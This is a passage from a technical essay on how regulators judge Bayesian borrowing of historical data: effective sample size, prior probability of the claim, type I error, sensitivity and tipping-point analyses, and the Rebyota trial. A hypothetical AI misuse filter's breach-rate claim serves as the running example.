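The filter's developer would need only a few lines to provide most of what FDA recommends in the draft. The prior's mean is about 1 in 4,000, already a quarter of the claimed limit. Its ESS by simple count is 4,001, compared with 2 for the flat prior. FDA suggests comparing such values with those from a noninformative or minimally informative prior, and using them to compare candidate priors.

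The agency also describes two ratios. The first divides the prior's ESS by the size of the planned trial, which gives 4.0 for the filter. The second divides the prior's ESS by the sum of that ESS and the trial size, which gives 80%. The second is easier to explain to non-statisticians because it is the share of the total evidence that existed before the test began.

An ESS can exceed the number of patients in the old study without any error. FDA says this may happen when outcomes vary more in the new population than in the old one. Each new patient then provides less information, so it takes more of them to match the information from the old study. A reviewer who sees an ESS larger than its source sample should ask for the reason. Greater variability would be an acceptable one, but it does not explain the filter's ESS of 23,870.

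FDA further asks applicants to give the ESS across the entire plausible range of outcomes, with summaries such as the maximum and the mean. This matters most for dynamic priors, such as the earlier mixture with 1% of its weight on Beta(1, 4000) and 99% on the flat prior. Here is what that mixture would borrow under the 2010 formula, with the flat prior for V1:

| Breaches in 1,000 attempts | Weight on the old data after the test | Attempts borrowed |
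|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | about 3,800 |
| 1 | 62% | about 410 |
| 2 | 24% | about −110 |
| 5 | 0.3% | about −10 |

The negative figures mean that the analyst is less certain than with the flat prior alone. After two breaches, the two components of the mixture are centred on different rates and both keep substantial weight, so the posterior spreads to cover both rates. FDA acknowledged in 2010 that a study may "borrow negatively" from very different earlier results.

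The maximum in this example is about 3,800 attempts, but the mean is only about 35 when each outcome is weighted by its probability under the mixture. Most of that probability falls on tests with hundreds of breaches, which are likely under the flat component. Reporting only the mean would make the prior look harmless, even though the prior supplies most of the evidence in the one case where the claim passes. The developer should also state which outcomes it averaged over and why they are plausible.

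A single figure computed before the test can be just as misleading. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), which describes the RBesT software package, includes a method called moment matching. This method finds the standard distribution with the same mean and variance as the prior and takes the ESS from that distribution's parameters. The paper warns that the results tend to be very low. For the 1% mixture, moment matching gives an ESS of fewer than two attempts, about the same as for the flat prior, but the clean test then moves 89% of the weight to the old data.

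For this reason, FDA says it is important to reassess the ESS of a dynamic prior after the trial. It suggests the applicant could also update its measures of how strongly it borrowed. The final report should show the posterior results under other priors with different degrees of borrowing.

### Measuring borrowing after the data are in

*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (Ohigashi, Murasaki and Gosho, 2026) reviews ways to measure this borrowing when the prior comes from several old control groups. A control group receives a placebo or the standard treatment, and borrowing from earlier ones lets a trial enrol fewer patients in its own. The paper is presented as a scoping review, a type of survey that maps the methods in a field, but it reports neither a search strategy nor the number of papers included, so readers can't judge how complete its list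 of measures is.

Their main overall measure is the effective historical sample size, which is the ESS of the posterior for the control group minus the number of control patients in the new trial. It resembles the borrowed number in the 2010 formula, but they compute it with the local information ratio.

They then analysed two real trials, applying eight borrowing methods to each. The first tested secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. In that trial, 14 of 23 treated patients and 1 of 6 control patients responded, and eight earlier control groups supplied another 513 patients. All eight methods showed a benefit, with broadly similar intervals, but the amount borrowed ranged from 27.1 to 269.3 patients. A reader who saw only the estimated benefit could not have known that one method borrowed about ten times as much as another.

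These figures also show that FDA's 2010 marker is ambiguous about whether to compare the amount borrowed with the control group or the whole trial. The smallest amount borrowed, 27.1 patients, is more than four times the size of the control group but slightly less than the whole trial of 29. The control group is the fairer comparison because the borrowed patients all stand in for controls, and by that standard every method borrowed too much.

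The second trial tested resveratrol in Alzheimer's disease and had 55 control patients, with 709 more available from five earlier studies. The methods again led to the same inconclusive result but borrowed different amounts of information from the earlier studies. A meta-analytic-predictive prior, which uses the spread among old studies to predict the new control result, borrowed the equivalent of 9.4 patients, while a method that groups similar studies into clusters borrowed the equivalent of 259.3.

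For some methods, the borrowing could also be traced to individual studies. Patients in the new control group declined by an average of 4.8 points on a scale of mental ability, compared with 8.7 and 8.0 in two of the earlier studies. The clustering method borrowed almost nothing from those two and borrowed heavily from the other three, where the decline was between 4.4 and 6.1. A large total can therefore come from borrowing selectively from studies that match the new control group, which is easier to defend than borrowing equally from all of them.

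Ohigashi and colleagues recommend reporting the treatment effect, the overall amount borrowed and, where possible, a measure for each source. The measures for individual sources are still the weak point:

- Power priors give each source a discount factor, while other methods give the probability that a source is exchangeable with the new trial or belongs to the same cluster. These quantities all run from 0 to 1 but mean different things, so reviewers can't compare them directly.
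- Meta-analytic-predictive priors combine the sources before the new data arrive and have no separate measure for each one afterwards.
- Models that estimate a bias for each source show how far it conflicts with the new trial, but not how many patients the analysis borrowed from it.

A small trial may also provide too little information about its sources for any measure to be useful. With only six control patients in the arthritis trial, the power-prior method gave all eight sources a discount factor close to 0.5, near the centre of the prior for those factors. A reader might conclude that every source was moderately relevant, but the data had hardly affected these factors. The paper also warns that high borrowing does not show that an old study is clinically comparable. Comparability depends on the patients, the outcomes and the design.

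### Reporting software

Software can produce much of this paperwork. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents a free package for the statistical language R that helps users build a prior, check it against the data and try alternatives. One command generates a report with tables, plots, a written justification and a checklist that Penn describes as aligned with FDA's 2026 draft.

Penn lists quantifying the prior's influence, for example with an ESS, among FDA's expectations, and claims that the package supports each of them directly. The features he cites include a record of how much the historical studies varied and several alternative priors, but no ESS. His demonstration, on an invented cancer trial, doesn't report one either, though it is easy to calculate from his figures. The pooled prior has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.1086, so moment matching gives an ESS of about 18.5 patients.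 Reporting this would have been reassuring, since it is less than half the 40 patients in the interim analysis.

One independent researcher wrote the package and says that a companion paper with a fuller assessment against FDA's draft is in preparation. Until someone else has tested the package, an applicant should treat its checklist as a reminder of what to include. A reviewer who receives such a report should still look for the ESS, the formula used to calculate it and the number of real observations it represents.

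## The prior probability of the claim and the rate of wrong approvals

An effective sample size of 4,001 attempts measures how much weight the developer's prior carries. It doesn't show whether the prior had already settled the claim before the test, or how often a filter that should fail would pass. FDA asks applicants for a figure on each in its 2010 device guidance, though statisticians still disagree about the second.

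### The claim before the test

The prior probability of the claim is the probability that the claim is true according to the prior alone. FDA recommends that device makers calculate it whenever they use an informative prior, and says it should not be too high. What counts as too high depends on the case, but the agency suggests that it should be lower than the success criterion for the posterior.

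The misuse filter's prior exceeds that ceiling. Under Beta(1, 4000), the probability that the breach rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98.2%, which is already above the 95% criterion. The developer's claim therefore met the criterion before the testers made any attempts, and the test could change the outcome only by making the claim fail.

Most models have no formula this simple. FDA suggests running the analysis program without any data, so that it draws values from the prior alone. The share of draws that satisfy the claim is the prior probability. Out of 100,000 draws from the filter's prior, about 98,200 would fall below the limit.

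FDA's reason, given in the same passage, is that a favourable prior could mask unfavourable results from the new study. The clean test does not show this danger, so suppose that one of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded. The observed rate is then 1 in 1,000, the limit that the developer claims to beat. With the informative prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 4999) and the claim still passes, at about 96.0%. With the flat prior, the posterior is Beta(2, 1000) and the probability is 26.5%. If a second attempt had also succeeded, the claim would fail under the informative prior, but its probability would still be 87.5%.

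The ceiling is lenient. A developer could propose Beta(1, 2994), which gives the claim a prior probability just under 95%, and pass after one clean attempt. FDA's marker for excessive borrowing is stricter. A developer that borrows 1,498 attempts by the simple count and runs 1,498 new ones starts with a prior probability of about 78%.

If the prior probability of the claim is over the ceiling, the applicant can discount the prior. For hierarchical priors, FDA suggests increasing the assumed variation between studies until the prior probability falls to the desired level. In the filter's case, counting the old attempts at half weight lowers the prior probability to about 86%, and a single breach would then fail the claim. But a discount chosen to hit a target is no longer an estimate of how relevant the old data are, so an applicant that sets its discount this way should say so.

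The 2026 draft for drugs doesn't repeat the ceiling, although its warning about undiscounted adult data in children's trials reflects the same worry.

### How often a borderline filter would pass

The type I error rate is how often the procedure would accept the claim when the true rate is at the borderline where the claim should be rejected. To estimate it, an applicant simulates many trials at that borderline rate and calculates the fraction that succeed. FDA recommends a table that gives the probability of success at several true rates, including rates at which the product deserves approval, where the probability of success is called power.

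With the informative prior, the developer passes the filter's test if it sees at most one breach. At a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the probabilities of zero breaches and of one breach are each 36.8%, so the type I error rate is about 74%. The table compares this analysis with a flat-prior design that runs 2,994 attempts and allows no breach.

| True breach rate | Informative prior, 1,000 attempts | Flat prior, 2,994 attempts |
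|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4,000 | 97% pass | 47% pass |
| 1 in 1,000 (borderline) | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 200 | 4% | almost none |

A filter with a leak rate twice the limit would pass the developer's analysis about 40% of the time. The flat-prior design would almost never approve such a filter, but it would also reject a filter with a leak rate a quarter of the limit more than half the time.

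### Why strict control leaves no room for borrowing

The flat-prior design has a type I error rate of almost exactly 5%, which matches its 95% criterion. FDA lists several ways an applicant could try to bring the informative analysis down to the same rate, including a higher success criterion, a heavier discount and a larger trial.

None of them works well here. With a criterion of 97%, one breach would fail the claim, and the error rate would fall to 37%, which is how often a borderline filter produces a clean test. A stricter criterion could lower the rate further only by failing clean tests too, which would bring it to zero. Discounting the old data by half also gives 37%. Running 6,000 attempts with the original prior and criterion would still approve more than a quarter of borderline filters, because the larger test also tolerates more breaches.

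Every claim of this kind faces the same obstacle. The strictest rule that can be passed allows no breaches, and its type I error rate over n attempts is 0.999ⁿ. That rate falls to 5% only when n reaches about 2,995, whatever the prior. If a regulator insisted on 5%, the old data would therefore be no use to the developer, however good they were.

FDA said in 2010 that it strives for "reasonable control" of the type I error rate, but may accept a less stringent level when the prior information is good. The level it accepts depends mainly on its confidence in that information, and also on how serious a wrong approval would be. The agency finds an inflated error rate easier to accept when it results from a large amount of valid prior information than when it results from badly chosen studies.

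The 2010 guidance also allows an applicant to alter the calculation, for example by averaging the error rate over the failing values, weighted by the prior. For the filter, this lowers the rate only from 74% to about 65%, because under the prior most failing filters are just over the limit. A developer that reported the average would have to label it clearly, since a reviewer could easily mistake it for the rate at the borderline.

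### FDA's two objections in 2026

Borrowing usually raises the type I error rate, so some statisticians have used the size of the increase to measure a prior's influence. In its 2026 draft, FDA recommends against using this measure and gives two reasons.

The first is philosophical. An applicant that borrows old data has assumed that they are relevant, and they point to a real effect. FDA therefore considers it inconsistent to judge the borrowing by what would happen if there were no effect. The filter's developer could make the same argument. Its prior gives only a 1.8% probability to a breach rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse, so the 74% applies to a situation that the developer considers very unlikely.

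This is a weak reason for a reviewer to ignore the 74%. The reviewer doesn't have to share the developer's prior, and wants to know what happens if it is wrong. The draft asks for nearly the same calculation elsewhere. FDA wants applicants to explore conflict between the prior and the data by simulating a broad range of true effects, including no effect in the target population. The share of simulated trials with no effect that succeed is the type I error rate.

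FDA's second reason is that, with a dynamic prior, the error rate alone would not fully show the prior's influence. If the treatment does nothing, the new results will tend to differ from the prior, so the analysis will borrow little from it and the error rate will rise less.

That protection works only if the data can reveal the conflict, and data on rare failures often can't. For example, suppose a mixture prior puts half its weight on Beta(1, 4000) and half on the flat prior. After one breach in 1,000 attempts, the weight on the old data rises to about 99%, and the claim passes with a posterior probability of 95.5%. The type I error rate is 74%, the same as with no discounting. Even a mixture with 1% on the old data has a rate of 37%. Both mixtures still protect against a filter that is much worse than the limit, because five or more breaches would look very different from the old record.

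FDA is right, though, that the type I error rate is a poor measure of the amount borrowed. In the filter's test, every Beta(1, b) prior with b between 1,995 and about 3,700 gives the same rate of 37%, although the prior with the largest b borrows nearly twice as much as the one with the smallest. Effective sample size distinguishes between them. The type I error rate instead shows the consequences of borrowing from a source that turns out to be wrong, so the draft's objection to using it as a measure of borrowing is no reason to leave it out of a submission.

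### Bayesian power and correct decisions

Under the draft, applicants can set a success criterion based on posterior probability in two main ways. The first is to calibrate it to a type I error rate, typically 2.5% one-sided. FDA considers this approach suitable when the Bayesian method is used to run a complex adaptive trial or when the prior is noninformative. The second is to interpret the posterior probability directly, so that 98% means a 2% chance that the treatment doesn't work. FDA says it is critical in this case that the prior reflect the outside data accurately and comprehensively.

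If FDA agrees that a trial needs no calibration, the applicant reports Bayesian operating characteristics instead. Bayesian power is the probability of meeting the success criterion, averaged over a prior. The probability of a correct decision is the share of successful trials in which the treatment works. FDA compares it to the positive predictive value of a diagnostic test, which is the share of positive results that are correct.

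If 1,000 filters have true breach rates distributed exactly as the developer's prior predicts, about 982 satisfy the claim and 18 don't. After 1,000 attempts on each filter, about 960 filters pass, including 12 of the 18 that don't satisfy the claim. The Bayesian power is therefore 96%, and about 98.8% of the passes are correct. One side of the dispute would cite the roughly 1% of approvals that are wrong, and the other would cite the two thirds of bad filters that get approved.

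These figures assume that the developer's prior describes real filters. An applicant can test that assumption by using one prior in the final analysis (the analysis prior) and a different one to generate the true rates in the simulation (the design prior). FDA recommends trying several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones. In the table below, the analysis prior is always Beta(1, 4000), so the developer always passes with zero or one breach.

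| Design prior | Bayesian power | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4000), same as the analysis prior | 96% | 98.8% |
| Beta(1, 2000), old attempts at half weight | 89% | 91% |
| Beta(6, 4995), contractor's results included | 67% | 47% |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.2% | 45% |
| Every filter exactly at the limit | 74% | none |

The third row is the most worrying. If the developer had left out the contractor's five breaches, and those results applied to the new filter, more than half of its passes would be wrong. A developer that reported only the first row would be using its prior to justify itself.

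The last row is the type I error rate again, calculated from a design prior that puts all its probability on the borderline. This older measure therefore represents one extreme in a range of assumptions about the truth. The developer can report it alongside the others with almost no extra work, and the reviewer should help choose the design priors for the rows between.

### The argument over error rates

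Frank Harrell, a biostatistician, has long argued against tying Bayesian decisions to error rates. In Ji's summary, "wedding" the two causes conceptual and practical confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that the treatment works given the results. A type I error rate is instead a probability of results given an assumed truth. A regulator deciding on the filter already knows the test result but not the breach rate.

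In *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), Harrell praises the draft for proposing purely Bayesian operating characteristics, which he calls a first at FDA. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), is less positive. It remarks that the first approach on the draft's list is calibration to the type I error rate, which "does not sound encouraging", and cites an example of Harrell's in which mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning caused serious problems in a trial.

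Conventional and Bayesian calculations can agree in simple designs. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) considers a trial that must detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A conventional calculation with a 5% type I error rate and 90% power requires 857 patients. A Bayesian calculation also gives 857 if both hypotheses have equal prior probability, both kinds of error are equally serious and 92.8% of decisions must be correct. The filter's prior gives the two hypotheses odds of more than 50 to 1, so the two calculations are unlikely to agree in that case.

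Sokolova and colleagues also show how a success criterion follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong approval is K times as bad as a wrong refusal, the best rule is to approve when the probability that the claim is false is below 1/(1 + K). A 95% criterion therefore treats a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a 99% criterion treats it as 99 times as bad. A reviewer might well think 19 is too low for a filter that blocks requests for dangerous help.

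The paper favours expected utility over error rates. Its utility-maximising designs needed only 14 to 26 patients per group, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but had much lower power. It says that Bayesian designs for confirmatory trials still need thresholds fixed in advance and simulations of their performance.

The best argument for keeping the error rate is that it doesn't depend on anyone's prior. A regulator reviews many products from applicants who choose their own priors and profit from approval. If each test has a 5% type I error rate, about 5% of borderline products are approved, however optimistic the applicants were. The 98.8% figure for correct passes holds only if the priors were right. Harrell is correct about which probability the regulator needs, but the regulator can't safely calculate it from the applicant's prior.

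Strictly limiting wrong approvals also does harm, because more treatments that work are rejected. Berry Consultants, which designs Bayesian trials and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that a focus on type I errors neglects this part of the regulator's wider duty to public health. The flat-prior design shows the same problem, since it would reject more than half of filters with a breach rate of 1 in 4,000.

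The draft leaves applicants unsure whether FDA will expect calibration. RAPS reported that BIO, a biotechnology trade group, agreed with FDA that calibration isn't always necessary but asked for a "clearer delineation of when calibration is expected".

### ICH E20 on adaptive designs

An applicant that files in several countries also has to consider ICH's draft E20 guideline of June 2025. It covers adaptive confirmatory trials, which can change in planned ways after an interim look at the data.

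The E20 draft hosted by FDA describes controlling the chance of a false positive conclusion as essential to regulatory decision-making. The common way to do this is to limit the type I error rate. E20 says other approaches may be appropriate "when the reasons for their use are clear" and the conclusions are robust enough, and it covers Bayesian methods in a separate section. It also recommends that simulations include a benchmark design whose behaviour is well understood. The flat-prior test with 2,994 attempts would serve as that benchmark for the filter.

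The Bayesian parts of E20 have been difficult to agree on. Slides from a September 2025 meeting of the European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians (EFSPI, 2025) state that E20's principles apply to both conventional and Bayesian methods. The slides list several challenging topics, including whether to set general requirements for Bayesian confirmatory trials or only requirements specific to adaptive designs. In June 2026, EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* was still inviting further examples of where Bayesian methods could be used. Until regulators settle the matter, an applicant would be unwise to leave out the type I error rate just because one FDA draft might allow it.

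### Experience with device reviews

FDA reviewed Bayesian device trials before it had guidance on them. The 2026 draft attributes the use of type I inflation as a measure of borrowing to a paper by Gene Pennello and Laura Thompson about their experience reviewing such trials. The 2010 guidance cites the same paper several times, including on how to choose a sample size. The drug and biologics centres have thus advised against a measure that the device reviewers helped to introduce.

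Some of the difference may come from what device makers used Bayesian methods for. In the 2010 guidance, FDA cites the spinal implant INTERFIX, whose maker used early measurements to predict later outcomes and justify stopping the trial early. It also cites another spinal implant, BAK/Cervical, as an example of combining results across the centres of one trial. Neither example uses a prior built from earlier studies, so a limit on the type I error rate would not have made old data worthless the way it does for the filter.

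The device centre seems to have put more weight on error rates since then. Wilson and Mortillo, writing for the law firm Hogan Lovells in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, report that in some recent experience the centre has been more comfortable with Bayesian designs that can be justified in conventional terms, such as type I error control, even where posterior probability was the natural measure. This is a law firm's impression, not a count of decisions, but it fits the 2010 guidance, which still applies to devices. The device centre has not adopted the 2026 draft, so a device maker with the filter's prior would have to explain both the 98.2% and the 74%.

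## Sensitivity analysis and conflict between prior and data

The 98.2% and the 74% describe the filter's test before anyone runs it. After the test, the reviewer also needs to know whether the 99.3% would hold under a different prior, and whether the new data agree with the developer's prior. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other priors. A check for prior-data conflict compares the prior's predictions with what the testers observed.

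### What FDA asks for

In its 2010 device guidance, FDA says it "may recommend" a sensitivity analysis and lists alternative priors among several assumptions the applicant might vary. Elsewhere in the guidance, it is firmer and recommends that applicants check their models against different priors.

The 2026 draft leaves less room for doubt. FDA calls the evaluation of sensitivity a "necessary part" of statistical inference in clinical trials. It describes the choice of prior as a critical assumption, particularly when the prior is informative and has a large effective sample size. The applicant should plan the alternative priors in the protocol and then include in the final report:

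- the posterior results under priors with different degrees of borrowing
- an assessment of prior-data conflict, with a comparison of the model's predictions and the observed data
- the software and its version, with documented code for the main analyses and the sensitivity analyses
- the random seeds, if the analysis relies on random sampling.

### Eight priors for one clean test

A sensitivity table for the filter could look like this. Every row uses the same 1,000 attempts without a breach.

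| Prior | Basis | Probability of the claim before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4000) | Old attempts at full weight | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Beta(1, 3000.25) | Old attempts at 75% weight | 95% | 98.2% |
| Beta(1, 2000.5) | Old attempts at 50% weight | 86% | 95.03% |
| Beta(1, 1000.75) | Old attempts at 25% weight | 63% | 86% |
| Beta(6, 4995) | Contractor's results included | 38% | 55% |
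| Beta(1, 693) | Even odds on the claim | 50% | 82% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Jeffreys' prior | 2% | 84% |
| Beta(1, 1) | Flat prior | 0.1% | 63% |

The claim passes only in the first three rows, so the developer's case depends on giving the old attempts at least half weight and leaving out the contractor's results.

Statisticians call both Jeffreys' prior and the flat prior noninformative, yet their results differ by 21 percentage points. FDA acknowledges in the draft that no single approach to noninformative priors is universally preferred. It also warns that such a prior can have a large effect when the data carry little information about a quantity, because it may put weight on values everyone knows are unlikely. A test for a rare failure that finds no failures is one such case.

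Sokolova and colleagues make a similar complaint about trials that compare two response rates. If the analyst gives each rate its own Jeffreys' prior, the implied prior for their difference puts most of its weight near plus or minus 100 percentage points. Real treatments rarely have effects that large, and they call this prior "misinformative". An applicant that reports a noninformative baseline should therefore say which prior it used.

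Beta(1, 693) serves as a sceptical prior. FDA says sceptical priors express doubt about very large treatment effects, and suggests them for fields where several related drugs have failed. Their use has not been standard in drug development. For the filter, a comparable choice is a prior that gives the claim even odds.

This prior leaves the claim with a lower probability than Jeffreys' prior does, even though Jeffreys' prior started it at only 2%. Jeffreys' prior puts nearly all of its remaining weight on breach rates far above the limit, which a clean test rules out. Beta(1, 693) puts most of its remaining weight on rates between 1 and 5 in 1,000, and a clean test can't exclude the lower part of that range. A sceptical prior is a harder test of the claim because it gives more weight to the possibility that the filter only just fails.

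### Finding the tipping point

A sensitivity table shows the verdict under a chosen set of priors, whereas a tipping-point analysis starts from the verdict and finds the weakest prior that still supports the claim.

FDA described the idea for missing data in 2010, citing a submission from the spinal implant maker Sulzer Spine-Tech. The analyst calculates how much the missing patients would have to differ from the others to change the conclusion. In the 2026 draft, FDA asks for results at several degrees of borrowing, but not for the degree at which the conclusion changes.

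The weakest Beta(1, b) prior that lets the filter pass after the clean test has b = 1,995. The developer assumed b = 4,000, about twice what it needed.

A non-statistician can judge the same result more easily as a prior probability. Under Beta(1, 1995), the probability that the claim is true is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁹⁵, or about 86%. Within this family of priors, only someone who was at least 86% sure of the claim before the test should accept it afterwards.

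The developer can also look for the tipping point in the old test record. The beta-binomial rule adds old and new breaches, so one breach among the 3,999 old attempts would leave the claim's probability at 96.0%, and two would lower it to 87.5%. Because two missed breaches would reverse the verdict, a reviewer who knows this can check the old logs for attempts that the testers might have misclassified.

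A tipping point depends on which family of priors the analyst searches. Among the symmetric priors Beta(a, a), which include the flat prior and Jeffreys' prior, the claim passes once a falls below about 0.19. Beta(0.1, 0.1) is worth a fifth of an attempt by the simple count, which adds the two parameters, and with this prior the claim passes at 97.6%. An applicant could present this as proof that the claim needs almost no prior information.

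The proof would be misleading because Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives the claim a prior probability of 25%, compared with 0.1% under the flat prior, and puts only about 4% on rates between 1 and 5 in 1,000. A clean test therefore eliminates nearly all the prior weight on alternatives to the claim. The applicant should name the family of priors it searched and report the claim's prior probability at the tipping point, because effective sample size alone would not reveal the problem.

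### When the data contradict the prior

FDA quotes its formal definition of prior-data conflict from a 2006 paper by Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov. A conflict occurs when the prior puts its mass "primarily on distributions in the sampling model for which the observed data is surprising". For the filter, each possible breach rate gives a distribution for the number of breaches in 1,000 attempts. The prior conflicts with the data if the observed number is very improbable under the rates to which the prior gives most probability.

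To check this, the analyst calculates how probable different numbers of breaches were under the prior. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability of at least one breach in n attempts is n/(b + n), which is 20% for b = 4,000 and n = 1,000. For the same values, the probability of two or more breaches is about 4%, and of three or more about 0.8%.

A clean test and a single breach therefore both agree with the developer's prior under the usual convention of raising an alarm when the probability falls below 5%. But one breach in 1,000 attempts is an observed rate equal to the limit and four times what the prior predicted. That result should worry a reviewer, especially as the claim would still pass.

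The alarm would go off at two breaches, when the claim has already failed, so the check adds nothing to the verdict in this example. A filter exactly at the limit would pass 74% of tests, and the alarm would not go off in any of them.

In the paper on the *bayprior* software, Penn warns that conflict checks usually lack the power for a yes-or-no decision. The package offers five measures of conflict, including a p-value proposed by the statistician George Box, but Penn points out that all five depend on the same standardised distance between the prior and the data. Five reassuring results therefore count as one piece of evidence.

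The package's formulas also suit rare failures poorly, because they treat both the prior and the data as bell-shaped. For the filter, Penn's formula gives a Box p-value of 0.47 after one breach and 0.22 after two. The p-value doesn't fall below 0.05 until there are five breaches, an outcome with a probability of about 0.03% under the prior. For a beta prior, the exact calculation is no harder, and an applicant with few or no failures should use it.

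In its 2010 guidance, FDA suggests another check for cases with several old studies. The analyst finds the smallest gap between the new study's adverse event rate and the rate in any old study, then calculates how often the model would produce a gap at least that large if all the studies were exchangeable. A low probability is evidence against exchangeability. The filter has only one old version, so the analyst can't tell how large a gap between versions is normal.

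### Borrowing that shrinks and borrowing that does not

A conflict matters less if the analysis responds by borrowing less, as dynamic discounting is meant to do. The table compares the developer's static prior, Beta(1, 4000), with a mixture that gives equal weight to that prior and the flat prior.

| Breaches in 1,000 attempts | Estimated breaches per 1,000, static prior | Estimated breaches per 1,000, mixture | Mixture's weight on the old data after the test |
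|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 97% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 11.0 | below 0.01% |

After ten breaches, the static prior gives an estimated rate about a fifth of the observed one. By then the mixture gives the old data almost no weight, and its estimate is close to the observed rate. The more accurate estimate helps anyone who uses it to plan other safeguards around the filter.

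However, the mixture has little effect on the decision about the claim, which depends on whether there are zero, one or two breaches. In that range, the two columns of estimates are almost the same. FDA also notes that dynamic methods give the applicant more settings to choose, such as the measure of similarity and how fast borrowing declines. An applicant that relies on such a method for protection should show how much borrowing remains at the results where the decision changes.

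### Code, data and random seeds

The filter's results come from formulas that a reviewer can check with a calculator. Most Bayesian trials use models without such formulas, so analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates the posterior by drawing thousands of random values from it. With the same code, data, software version and seed (the number that starts the random number generator), a reviewer should be able to reproduce the applicant's figures.

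The choice of seed matters most when a result is close to the success criterion. Suppose the developer had given the old attempts half weight and estimated the posterior probability from 10,000 independent draws. The exact value is 95.03%, but the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. About 44% of seeds would give an estimate below 95%, and the developer could keep trying seeds until one gave an estimate above it. A reviewer with the code could expose this by running the code with more draws.

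FDA told device makers in 2010 that complex models and computations create more opportunities for errors and misunderstandings. It said its reviewers would verify results using the same software or another program, and recommended that applicants submit data and code electronically. The 2026 draft adds random seeds, the software version and an explanation of any departure from the planned computation to the recommended materials.

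Such checking reveals a small error in Penn's paper. The paper defines a "surprise index" as the distance between the prior mean and the observed result, divided by the prior's standard deviation. In its first worked example, the prior mean is 0.35, the standard deviation is 0.10 and the observed rate is 0.45, so the index should be 1.0. The paper reports 0.786, which comes from dividing by the combined spread of the prior and the data. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, but readers can find it only because the paper reports the inputs.

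### The Rebyota trial

Rebyota is an enema of gut microbes from donated stool, given to stop infection with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* from returning after antibiotics. Its developer, Rebiotix, planned two placebo-controlled phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each. FDA explains in a briefing document for its advisory committee that the company struggled to recruit because the agency's enforcement policy allowed doctors to give faecal transplants outside trials. The company proposed instead to run one phase 3 trial and combine its results with those of its earlier phase 2 trial.

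*Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* (Khanna, Assi and colleagues, 2022) reports the result. The trial randomised 289 patients to Rebyota or placebo in a 2:1 ratio, and the main analysis included 262 of them. Success meant eight weeks without diarrhoea from the infection. A hierarchical model borrowed data from the phase 2 patients who had received one dose or a placebo. Depending on the analysis, there were 80 to 87 of them, far fewer than in the new trial. The model was in the analysis plan before enrolment ended and before anyone could see results by treatment group.

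FDA accepted the borrowing because the two trials had similar designs, patients and doses. It considered the trials generally exchangeable but not identical, so it wanted a model that would borrow less if their results differed. The plan included two thresholds for the posterior probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. A probability above 0.9993275 would be persuasive enough to replace two successful trials, and a probability above 0.9750338 would count as a single successful trial. The thresholds correspond to one-sided type I error rates of 0.00125 and 0.025 only if the analysis borrows nothing.

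During its review, FDA asked the company to make the two trials more comparable, mainly by using the same rules to decide which patients to count. The table compares the planned and revised analyses with two simple flat-prior calculations from the published patient counts.

| Analysis | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Probability that Rebyota is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 alone, from counts | 71.2% | 62.4% | about 0.92 |
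| Company's planned model | 70.4% | 58.1% | 0.986 |
| Model with FDA's revisions | 70.6% | 57.5% | 0.991 |
| Both trials at full weight, from counts | 69.9% | 56.3% | about 0.994 |

Both versions of the model met the lower threshold and missed the higher one. The company also ran each version with two other definitions of the patient population, and all six results fell between 0.986 and 0.997. All six analyses borrowed from phase 2, so their agreement doesn't establish that the finding is robust. They varied which patients were counted, but the more important assumption was how much to borrow.

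Without the phase 2 data, the trial would probably have missed even the lower threshold. In a rough tipping-point calculation with a fixed discount, each phase 2 patient has to count for at least 0.4 of a phase 3 patient for the probability to reach 0.975. By the same calculation, the revised model's 0.991 corresponds to a weight of about 0.8, so the model gave the phase 2 data close to full weight even though it was meant to borrow cautiously.

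Whether 0.4 is reasonable depends largely on the placebo groups. In phase 2, 44% of placebo patients avoided a recurrence, compared with 62% in phase 3. If the true rates were equal, groups of these sizes would differ by that much only about 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for flagging prior-data conflict. Borrowing lowered the estimated placebo success rate by about five points and the Rebyota rate by less than one, so the lower placebo rate accounts for the whole increase in the estimated benefit, from 8.8 points to 13.1.

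The trials' entry criteria were also a plausible reason for the difference. The phase 2 trial generally required at least two earlier recurrences and the phase 3 trial only one, and patients with more recurrences are more likely to have another. Khanna and colleagues mention this when discussing the unexpectedly high placebo response, and add that a sensitive diagnostic test may have let in patients who weren't infected. The main text of their paper has no formal measure of conflict between the trials. FDA's revisions covered the definition of success, the length of follow-up and the patient populations, but not the number of earlier infections.

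The approval may still have been right. The phase 2 trial was randomised and tested the same product, its results pointed in the same direction, and FDA also had data from studies without a placebo group. *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Wang, 2022) records that the agency's review committee recommended approval on 30 November 2022. But the trial met its threshold because of the borrowing, and a table with a no-borrowing row would have shown this.

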